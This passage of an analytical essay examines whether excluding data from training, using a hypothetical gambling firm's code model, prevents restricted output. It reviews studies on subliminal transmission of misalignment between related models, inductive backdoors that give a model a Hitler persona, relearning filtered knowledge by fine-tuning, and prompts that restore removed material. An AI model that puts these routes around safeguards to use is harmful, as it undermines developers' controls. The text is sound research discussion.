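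The EleutherAI researchers explain the contrast with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. The knowledge they removed was precise and came from a small part of the training data. A propensity, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, requires no precise information. A model trained on data without insults still learns the words and grammar needed to write one, and a few examples in the prompt are enough to show it the style.

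This explanation is plausible, but EleutherAI presents it as a hypothesis. The biology models were four times as large as Maini and colleagues' models, and the two teams used different filters and tests. A cleaner experiment would use filters of similar accuracy to remove a set of facts and a behaviour from the same corpus, then compare how much of each the models still learned.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained on pictures from which a classifier had removed everything it considered unsafe. One of them still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The researchers argue that pictures missed by the classifier do not explain this. The rate rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe pictures. By contrast, EleutherAI's filtered models did not regain the missing biology knowledge when they trained on unrelated text. An image model can presumably combine parts of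 safe pictures into an unsafe one, but a language model cannot work out the result of an obscure experiment from unrelated articles.

Reviews of the field, including the one by Bengio and colleagues, make a similar distinction. Casper and colleagues find that filtering creates more lasting safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it covers toxicity, willingness to refuse, or a niche scientific topic. These reviews are not independent confirmation, however, because Stephen Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* study with Kyle O'Brien and also helped write Bengio and colleagues' report.

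The finding about niche topics suggests that filtering will work less well for the gambling firm, whose topic is a small part of programming. A model trained without any virology lacks both the facts and the background needed to reconstruct them. If a developer removes only a small part of a field, the model still learns the background. The firm can't remove that background because it is ordinary programming.

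Exclusion can also work against a developer whose real aim is to make the model behave a certain way. Suppose the firm wants its model to decline to build online casinos but to help with school raffles and with software that blocks gambling sites. The model can tell these requests apart more easily if it knows something about gambling. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue more generally in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more accurately when it knows the answers it must withhold.

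Lee and colleagues put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. Users never receive the marker. Of 166 virology questions that a model should answer, a model trained only to refuse hazardous questions refused 97, and one trained with the marker refused 33. They also varied how many of the marked answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54.

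They compared their method with refusal training and unlearning, but not with models trained from scratch on filtered data, so the results do not show that exclusion would have done worse. The method also leaves the knowledge in the model, and the researchers assume that attackers cannot obtain the weights. The method would therefore suit the firm if it offered its model only as an online service, but not if it published the weights. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is awkward when a developer mainly cares about what users can get from a model, but still consider it the safer option while refusals and other later safeguards are so easy to defeat.

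### Which parts of programming count as knowledge

EleutherAI's explanation suggests that exclusion suits information that is precise and appears in few documents. Some programming knowledge fits this description. Suppose a betting company's private software library has a function called `xq_post`, which takes five arguments in a particular order. The name and the order are arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the library's code or documentation is very unlikely to guess them. A keyword filter would also find the name easily, because the name has no other use. Roland and colleagues chose the programming language Lisp as a restricted topic to stand in for a similar case, a niche or private collection of code.

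Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Their example is attacking and defending computer systems.

A roulette game is even less like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The only precise facts it needs are the number of pockets and the payouts, which fit in one sentence. The rest is ordinary programming, which the model learns from files that a gambling filter should not remove.

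## How a model can write what no example taught it

The gambling firm's second premise fails if a model can build a roulette game from ordinary programming, without having seen an example. Code models combine familiar parts whenever they write a new program. Researchers have also found less well-known ways for a model to produce what its training data left out. An ordinary filtered model can infer a fact from scattered hints or complete a passage that the developer deleted. A model can also take on another model's traits from data that never mentions them, but only if the two are closely related.

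### A roulette game from permitted parts

Suppose the firm's filter has removed every gambling program and every article about roulette from the training data. A customer then describes each step the `settle` function should perform, from drawing a number between 0 and 36 to calculating the new balance, without naming the game.

The training data covers every part of a roulette program. The model learned to draw random numbers from dice exercises and statistics programs, and to update a balance from shop and bookkeeping software. Almost every file in the corpus compares two values. Each token only has to be probable given the request and the code so far. After `random.randrange(`, for example, the most likely next token is 37, which gives a number from 0 to 36 because Python leaves out the upper limit. Many programs in the training data use 10 in the same place to draw a digit from 0 to 9.

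The result changes if the customer asks for "a roulette game" and gives no rules. A model that knew only that the wheel has 37 pockets could work out from general probability that a fair payout is 36 to 1. It might then write a working game in which the house has no advantage, because the real payout, 35 to 1, is a convention that the model can't infer from knowing how to program. Perfect exclusion would keep this one number out of the model, but a customer who wants a roulette game probably already knows it.

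There is good evidence that language models can combine skills in ways their training data never did. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked models to write a short text on a random topic using several randomly chosen language skills, such as metaphor or a particular kind of argument. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million groups of five, and each group can be paired with any topic, so most of the requested texts had probably never been written. GPT-4 did reasonably well with groups of five. A 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. This made the models better at combining four or five skills, including skills left out of the fine-tuning. They had apparently learned something about combining skills in general, which is hard to remove with a topic filter.

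Combining parts becomes less reliable as programs get longer. If a program has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole program works with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.9, a program with 3 parts works 73% of the time and one with 20 parts only 12% of the time. At q = 0.99, the longer program works 82% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and models that can run their own code find and repair many of them. But the formula may help explain why a restricted ability can grow quickly when a developer improves a model's general programming ability. Almost all the parts are permitted, and the filter does not stop the model from getting better at them.

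Reinforcement learning can take a model further still, because it rewards whatever works. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human games, using only the rules and games against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs. This required a clear reward for winning. The gambling firm might reward its model for passing the unit tests of a card game or a raffle, which exercise many of the same routines as casino software, though it is unlikely to reward the model for building casinos.

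### What survived the removal in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best test of this on a leading code model comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as its later training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the rise to security material scattered through the general mid-training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. It also trained a version with nothing removed, which makes this one of very few such comparisons on a large commercial model.

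Moonshot compared the two on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test in which a model has three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered build 90.5%. Kimi K3, the predecessor, had solved 33.3%. The share of the improvement over K3 that survived the removal is therefore

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 0.83,

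or about five sixths. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, also gives scores for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All five percentages are whole numbers of twenty-firsts, so the test most likely has just 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
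| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If so, the measured effect of the removal is only two tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent trials, the 9.5-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with the removal having no effect, but also with it eliminating about half of the improvement. The released model's ten-task lead over K3 is much harder to explain by chance. The evidence that a large part of the improvement survived is therefore stronger than the evidence that the removal reduced it.

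Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the filter's effect. If every task were equally hard and a model solved it on each attempt with probability q, its score would be 1 − (1 − q)³. The three Kimi scores would then correspond to success rates per attempt of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the unfiltered build, so about 72% of the improvement remained after filtering. This correction is rough because tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that five sixths is a little high. The unfiltered build was also close to the maximum score, which limits how large a difference the test could show. IT之家 lists results for two harder or less saturated tests, but neither includes the unfiltered build. The released model scored 20.7% on ExploitGym, against 34.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 74.7% on ExploitBench, against 91.0%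 and 100%.

Moonshot attributes the security ability that survived to general coding and debugging skill. This is plausible, since someone looking for a security flaw spends much of the time reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Some outside evidence also suggests that the model's general skill had improved. IT之家 reports that on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above average for running commands reliably, while K3 scored 4.5% below average.

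But general coding ability does not seem to have improved nearly as much as exploitation did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 61.2% for the new model and 55.95% for K3 on the company's own test of long programming tasks. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, and the formula for combined parts shows that a small gain in general skill can produce a large gain on tasks with many steps. Still, a 5-point rise in coding alongside a 48-point rise in exploitation is a reason to consider other explanations.

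The most important alternative explanation is that the model already knew a lot about security. Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that it continued training an existing model, and IT之家 also reports that K3 was the base. The removal covered only the later stages, so the model could still draw on anything K3's base had learned about security. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. More reinforcement learning on ordinary programming may have made the model better at using knowledge it already had, in which case little of the surviving improvement would come from combining permitted parts.

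The removal may also have missed some security material. Maier points out that the announcement contains no information about the training data, so nobody outside the company can estimate the filter's recall. The experiment is therefore better evidence about late filtering than about the gambling firm's second premise, which concerns a model that did not train on the restricted material at any stage. To test the premise, Moonshot would have to filter the pretraining data as well and compare the two models again.

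Outsiders are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because Moonshot has published only the filtered model. Its weights have been on Hugging Face since 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with enough hardware can test it, but measuring the effect of removing the data requires comparing it with the unfiltered version.

### Security skill without security training

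Other developers have come to similar conclusions about security, although none has published a comparison like Moonshot's. ITPro reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.7, in spring 2026, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's cyber ability more than its other abilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the model as more capable overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but with about the same cyber ability. That result is consistent with partial success, but without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way, it is impossible to say how much cyber ability the experiment prevented.

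For later models, Anthropic described a milder approach of avoiding training specifically for security work. Ordinary web text and code still contain plenty about security, so this is not data exclusion, but it does show what general training can produce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 attributes any security skill the model has to general improvement, and reports that it exceeded the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic said much the same of its smaller model Sonnet 5. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached the same view after examining OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute sees such abilities increasingly emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and in working without supervision.

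SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable system at the time, at finding flaws but remained well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic says this is because it did not train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Finding a flaw is similar to ordinary debugging, which every code model practises, while exploiting one takes more specialised security skill. If Anthropic is right, general training teaches the parts of a restricted skill that overlap with ordinary coding much more readily than the specialised parts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways, so the training tasks may explain only some of the gap.

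Very little in a gambling program corresponds to the specialised part. On this evidence, leaving gambling out of training should reduce a model's ability less than leaving security out does, even if the firm's filter works better than Moonshot's.

### Facts pieced together from many files

A filter checks files one at a time, but a fact can be spread over many files that each look harmless. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover such a fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and the same unnamed city, identified only by a code number.

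One distance puts the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second distance gives another circle, which generally crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. A person would need to see the distances side by side to work this out. The researchers trained the models on the distances separately, then asked about the city without showing any of the distances or letting the models reason in writing. The models could still identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it.

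In another of their experiments, the training documents were short Python programs that each called a function with a meaningless name and gave its output for one input. If the function tripled its input and added 2, one document might show that 4 gives 14 and another that 10 gives 32. After training, the models could often write a correct definition of the function and work backwards from an output to the input. Code corpora contain many examples of this form, because a unit test typically lists an input and the expected output. If the firm deletes a file called `roulette.py` but keeps a test showing that function `p4` turns a stake of 2 into 70 and a stake of 10 into 350, the payout of 35 to 1 is still in the data.

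Treutlein and colleagues found the effect unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that newer models may do better still. The experiments also made the task easier than it would be in ordinary pretraining. Each model had a short final stage of training on many examples about the same hidden object, always under the same name. In a pretraining corpus, a few tests of `p4` would be scattered among billions of other files, and other programmers would use the name `p4` for something else.

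The models also already had the concept they needed. GPT-4 had learned about Paris, including where it is, and only had to connect the code number with that city. A model trained without any text about roulette has no concept of roulette. It could perhaps learn that `p4` multiplies by 35, and write code that does so, without being able to connect this to a request for a roulette game.

Later research found a clear limit on models' ability to combine separately learned facts, and a more worrying case in which they write out their reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts that together answered a question. For example, one fact might name a person's spouse and the other the spouse's city of birth. When the two facts had appeared in separate documents and the model had to answer at once, it did no better than chance. When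 it could write out its reasoning, it recalled each fact in turn and usually combined them correctly. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, so this limit protects a developer much less than it would have in 2023.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports a worrying case in which a model was fine-tuned on 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a fondness for the composer Wagner. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects as well. Even an accurate filter would have kept all 90 items if it checked them one at a time. The result depended on the model having already learned who Hitler was, just as GPT-4's result depended on having learned about Paris. Scattered evidence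 is therefore more dangerous when a developer filters only the later training stages, because the base model has already learned the concepts that the evidence points to.

### Deleted text that a model completes anyway

A model can complete a passage word for word even after that passage has been removed from its training data, although developers and courts sometimes treat exact completion as evidence that the model trained on the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model from scratch and collected passages that it could complete word for word. They then deleted every sequence in the training data that shared a long enough run of tokens with those passages, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

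Much of this happened because the search for shared runs of text had missed near-copies, so the retrained model learned the passages from slightly different versions, just as models learn from the examples that any filter misses. Searching for shorter runs finds more near-copies but also deletes more unrelated text, and the researchers concluded that no single length works well for every passage.

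In a second set of experiments, they fine-tuned existing models on data made to exclude the target passage. They cut the passage into overlapping fragments surrounded by random tokens, left out some of its tokens, or changed the case of its letters so that the token sequence no longer matched. The models could still complete the original. Such data looks odd to a reader, and an ordinary filtered corpus is unlikely to contain anything like it by accident, so the result matters more when someone is deliberately trying to get a text past a filter.

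A model can also complete a passage it has never seen in any form, if the passage is predictable enough. If a model gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9, it reproduces all 30 exactly about 4% of the time, and at 0.97 it does so about 40% of the time. Code is often this predictable. The original code in the renaming study by Qu and colleagues had a perplexity of 1.04, or a typical probability of about 0.96 per token, which gives a 31% chance of reproducing 30 tokens. Some of that code may have been in the model's training data, which would make it more predictable, but much code is repetitive anyway, because programmers follow the same conventions and there are only a few natural ways to write a short function that does a simple job.

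The gambling firm might delete a file containing `settle`, confirm that no copy remains, and still see the model write the same function line for line when a customer describes it. That would not show that the filter had missed a file. But if the firm had promised that the model could not write the program, it would have broken that promise even though the file was gone. However, a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long file with unusual names and arbitrary details exactly unless it trained on some version of that file.

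### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output never mentions the preference. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every response that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

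The effect also appeared with source code. The teacher wrote short programs, and the researchers used a stronger language model to remove any that referred even subtly to the favourite animal. The student still took on the preference. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. In that test, the teacher was a model that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists. Its student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

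Neither a keyword filter nor a classifier that looks for meaning would find anything in such data. The researchers had language models inspect the data for the traits, but the models did not detect them. Putting the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them did not pass on the preference either. The signal seems to consist of small patterns in the teacher's choices that affect a student only by changing its parameters.

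These regularities work only between closely related models. The preference passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to another, but not to Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with a different base. A simplified calculation shows why. Let d be the small change to the parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output of the shared base responds to each parameter. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, its parameters change by

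s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0,

so the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, but never moves away. Nothing in this calculation requires the input to have anything to do with the trait. But it does require both models to have the same J. A student with a different base responds differently to its parameters, and imitating the teacher on lists of numbers need not push it towards the teacher on anything else. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the calculation explains the result better than it predicts its size.

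A model trained from scratch on filtered human text does not meet this condition. Developers now often train on data from other models, such as the web pages that the Qwen team had another of its models rewrite, but that alone does not create the problem if the models have different bases. The risk arises when a developer makes several models from one base and uses one of them to write training data for another. For instance, the gambling firm might download a base model and fine-tune one copy for a licensed casino. If the firm then had that copy write harmless programming exercises to train a second copy, which it sold to everyone else, deleting every mention of gambling from the exercises might not be enough.

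It is uncertain what would pass between the copies. The main experiments transmitted preferences and general tendencies, and none tested whether a student learns to write a particular kind of program. One small experiment did transmit an ability. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting parameters on images of random noise. The student learned to imitate only some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, yet it classified more than half of the real digits correctly. But it was trained on the teacher's exact numerical outputs, which carry much more information than a written program does. A tendency to add betting features unasked therefore seems more likely to pass through a set of exercises than knowledge of how a casino settles its accounts. The firm can avoid both by having people, or a model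 with a different base, write the exercises.

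## Restricted material supplied after training

The gambling firm's third premise is that a model cannot produce what it did not learn in training. Even if the filter caught every gambling program and the model learned nothing about roulette from other files, the premise would fail for many requests, because a language model uses its prompt as well as its parameters.

### Learning from the prompt

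In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task that its prompt explains or demonstrates, even if its training data contained no such task. The model's parameters do not change. The model calculates the probability of each token from all the tokens before it, so a rule at the start of a long prompt can affect the code the model writes after the prompt.

This ability comes from ordinary training, because a model predicts the next token better when it makes better use of the earlier ones. Source code develops this ability especially well. Programmers constantly define functions whose names occur in no other project and call them a few lines later, and a model has to use the definition to predict the call. DeepSeek's developers extended this training across files by placing each file after the ones it depends on. A gambling filter leaves almost all of this code in the data, and a firm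 that removed that code would no longer have a useful code model.

A model with no knowledge of roulette might write a game that pays 36 to 1. A customer can correct this by adding one sentence to the request: "A winning number pays 35 to 1." The customer could also paste in the full rules, or paste in a roulette program and ask for it in another programming language. Translating the program requires knowledge of the two languages but not of gambling.

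Customers may not have to paste anything if the model runs as a coding agent, which can open files, run commands and often search the web. An agent working on a casino's repository can read its payout tables, tests and documentation before writing any code. If the repository contains no roulette game, the agent can search for "roulette" and read the rules on a web page that the firm may have deleted from the training data.

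One line of documentation in the prompt is enough for a model to use even the private function `xq_post`, which is unusually well suited to exclusion from training data. In this case, though, only people with access to the betting company's library have that line.

### EleutherAI's open-book test

EleutherAI measured this effect on the biology models it had trained with and without filtering. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 restricted papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without the abstracts, but that other people would find hard without them and trivial with them. Each model took a closed-book test, with only the question in the prompt, and an open-book test, with the abstract as well.

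The filtered model did little better than random guessing on the closed-book test but came close to the unfiltered model on the open-book test. EleutherAI thinks the small remaining gap may exist because the best results need knowledge from both the parameters and the prompt. It shows the scores in a chart and does not give exact figures.

The open-book test was easier than using a search engine. Every abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading, whereas a search can return several pages that contradict each other. The test also measured only whether a model could answer factual questions, not whether it could use an unfamiliar text to carry out a task. This limitation matters less for roulette, because the rest of the work is ordinary programming. In a scientific task, a filtered model may also lack the background needed to apply what it reads.

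### A second safeguard

EleutherAI also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining by training small sets of extra parameters in several of the model's layers. These parameters leave the model's internal activity roughly unchanged on harmless text but push it in an unrelated direction on restricted text, so the model can no longer process that text properly. The safeguard responds to the subject of the text, whether the knowledge comes from the model's parameters or the prompt.

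Filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse on the open-book test, even though the test supplied the answers. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers. Filtering remained effective after further training on unrelated text, whereas circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the models trained only on Wikipedia articles. No combination of safeguards withstood further training on the restricted papers followed by an open-book test.

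Circuit breaking would be harder to apply to gambling software. The firm would have to train it on examples of gambling code, and if a customer described the `settle` function in neutral terms, the prompt would look like a bookkeeping task. A safeguard that reacted to that prompt would probably also damage the model's bookkeeping code.

### Why removing knowledge does not control content

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) base a general argument on this weakness. They consider perfect unlearning, which would leave a model as if it had never trained on the removed material, so their argument also applies to a developer who excludes all of the material from the start.

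They illustrate this with a model that has learned six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger to stop people from using the model to reason about tigers, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and "ear", "eye" and "tail" for cats. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat in the prompt and ask questions about it. The developer could remove the features too, but the model would then lose zebras as well. The gambling firm has the same problem with the parts that roulette shares with ordinary programs.

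Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after perfect removal, and X̂ the restricted material that users ask about. The argument is that there is a prompt for which

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

The right prompt makes the cleaned model answer as the original would. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They conclude that unlearning can control what a model learns in training but not what it does in use, so a developer who wants to regulate content also needs to filter requests and responses. They exclude privacy from their argument because someone who asks a company to delete their personal data wants it out of the model, and a user who already has that data can hardly learn it from the model.

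*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but EleutherAI's open-book test a year later supports its main claim for factual knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues also see problems with the alternatives. A filter has to assess each request in context, and several harmless requests can add up to restricted content. A developer could instead teach the model that certain subjects are off limits, but would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can itself reveal information. Because neither exclusion nor outer filters are reliable enough alone, developers have reason to use both.

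### What it costs to supply the material

The formula assumes that someone can write the right prompt. To do that, a person must have the text or be able to find it, and must recognise which part matters. EleutherAI did this in advance for its open-book test by giving the model the one abstract that answered each question.

Supplying restricted material after training can take considerable work. EleutherAI's 24,453 restricted papers contain about 150 million tokens, judging by the length of its later training runs. A prompt of one million tokens would hold roughly 160 of the papers, less than 1% of them, so someone who does not know which paper matters cannot paste them all in.

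An agent with a search tool can do much of the searching for a user. EleutherAI argues that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is good when the person only wants the text. It is weaker for software, because a customer who can look up the rules of roulette may still be unable to write a roulette program. An agent can also read far more pages than most people would.

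Exclusion adds the most work for someone supplying the knowledge after training when that knowledge is extensive, scattered or private, and the least when it is short and public, such as the rules of roulette. It protects the function `xq_post` about as well as the betting company protects its documentation.

Exclusion can still be useful to a developer who can screen every request and response as well as the text that a tool fetches, because the two methods can complement each other. If the model lacks a fact, the prompt has to contain it, which gives a filter more to examine than a short question would. A person who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter off, but would still have to find the excluded material to supply it to the model.

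### Further training of open-weight models

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so EleutherAI tested its filtered models by training them on the removed papers. They still scored below the unfiltered model after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, had failed within several hundred steps. EleutherAI puts the improvement at more than tenfold.

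The filtered models did relearn some of the material, however, and EleutherAI expects that enough good data would eventually overcome the filtering. It therefore describes the models as resistant to such training but not robust against it. 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had originally trained on.

EleutherAI and Maiwald et al. both note that the computing power for this is cheap, but that suitable training data may be harder to get. EleutherAI estimates that a good dataset on a hazardous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. That is an obstacle for hazardous biology but hardly one for gambling software, because public repositories contain plenty of examples.

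Other experiments suggest that filtering can wear off much sooner. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones at predicting medical articles after far less further training than EleutherAI's models had withstood. The results are compatible, because a model can probably pick up a field's style and vocabulary before it learns the facts that an exam tests. The models also differed in size and training. A developer therefore cannot assume that EleutherAI's figure of 300 million tokens will hold for other filtered models or other tests.

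Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make filtering more durable. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make some of the removed documents less probable, the reverse of normal training. These models still caught up eventually, but the largest needed about 20 times as much further training to do so as one with filtering alone. The smallest needed only three times as much, so the method may become more useful as models grow. It had little effect on performance on general text but somewhat worsened performance on biology, the permitted subject closest to medicine.

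### Giving the material back to vetted users

A developer can also take advantage of a filtered model's ability to use or relearn restricted material. EleutherAI proposes keeping the material in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. The developer would not need to retrain anything and could withdraw a user's access at once. The developer must host the model, however, and the method works only if other users cannot find the same material elsewhere. It would suit a casino's private accounting rules, but would do little to restrict the rules of roulette, because they are public.

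Another option is to train the excluded material back in, which Roland and colleagues call model branching. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, then copies it and trains each copy on one of the excluded subjects, for users who are allowed access to it. Roland and colleagues mixed general data into this second stage, a common way to keep a model from losing its general skills.

The researchers tested branching on the same four topics as GRAM. The branched models performed about as well as models trained separately from the start, and together they took about a fifth of the computing power. But the developer has to store and run a full model for each version. Small adapters on a shared base avoid this, but performance generally fell when the researchers switched on more than one adapter at a time. GRAM's modules did not have this problem. The restricted data also amounted to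 only 1% of the general data, so an adapter might be too small to learn a larger subject.

A licensed casino's copy of the model, trained on the deleted gambling programs, could learn how the parts of such programs usually fit together, which is hard to convey in a prompt.

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes private modules that run only for authorised users, as long as nobody compromises the system that checks permissions. That guarantee does not cover abilities in the shared parts of the model, what its tools are allowed to do, or authorised users who pass the output to others. For example, if a licensed casino published a roulette game written by its version of the model, an agent running the filtered version could find the code online and adapt it for anyone who asked.

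## What exclusion guarantees and how to test a claim about it

None of the failures described so far contradicts the guarantee that exclusion does give, because that guarantee concerns the model's parameters and not its output. Let D be everything the developer could have trained on, S the files it left out, and r the random choices made during training, such as the order of the files. The parameters are then

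θ = Train(D without S, r).

If someone rewrote every file in S, training with the same random choices would still produce exactly the same model. The files in S therefore had no influence on it, and it cannot have memorised a detail that appeared only in them.

The guarantee covers only files that the developer removed from every stage of training. It does not cover gambling programs that the firm's filter missed or surviving copies of a deleted file. The remaining data must also be independent of the removed files, and this condition fails if a model trained on those files generated some of that data.

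The model's output depends on θ and the prompt, and the guarantee does not limit what a prompt contains or what the model can learn from the remaining data. A language model also gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the operator cuts off the least likely tokens, every program has some chance of appearing, and exclusion can only make a roulette game less likely.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image generation. The model CommonCanvas was trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the training data included personal photographs in which the character appears, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Removing more data can fix this, but to keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might have to delete everything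 about comic books, spiders, the human form, and the colours red and blue.

The hope for a model that can do "everything but X" has been compared to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. Nobody knows a simple, reliable way to build a computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones, because the flexibility that makes a computer useful also lets it run those programs. Building a code model that can write any program except a gambling program would be difficult for the same reason.

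### Why copyright suits this guarantee better

In copyright, a guarantee about influence is close to what people want. To prove infringement in the United States, an owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's rights. Because infringement requires copying, "trained without it" is a sensible standard.

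Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, extended this standard to models that did train on protected works. For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model trained without access to C. In the stricter version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, output y and work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

Adding up the outputs that resemble C gives the same limit on the probability of producing any of them. Suppose k = 3 and the safe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing something similar to C. The limit for p is then 2³ × 1/1,000, or 8 in 1,000. With k = 10, it would be 1,024 in 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

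The limit is much tighter for exact copies of long works. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 1/2, it writes the whole passage with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. A model with k = 3 writes it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁷.

A developer can build such a model by splitting the data so that no protected work appears in both halves, then training a model on each half. The developer gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each protected work is missing from at least one model's training data, so a passage that only the other model has memorised gets a low probability. The value of k depends on how much the two models' probability distributions overlap for a given prompt. If they overlap by one eighth, k is 3.

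A model trained without any of the protected works can serve as its own safe model, so it meets the definition with k = 0, the best possible value. This does not help the gambling firm, which promised that there would be no gambling software, whatever its cause. The definition limits only how much the excluded files raise the probability of an output. If a model trained without any gambling programs writes a correct `settle` function from a neutral description 90% of the time, the limit with k = 0 is also 90%.

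The difference is clearest when the user supplies the text. Vyas and colleagues consider a user who pastes a protected work into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would also print it, so the model meets the definition. They find this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for text that a user pastes into it. By the same reasoning, the firm's model would not be at fault for translating a customer's roulette program into another language, but it would still have written gambling software.

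### Criticism of near access-freeness

The definition also has weaknesses when applied to copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy it and still let users copy training data word for word. One problem is that the limit applies per prompt. Each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of it, however small k is.

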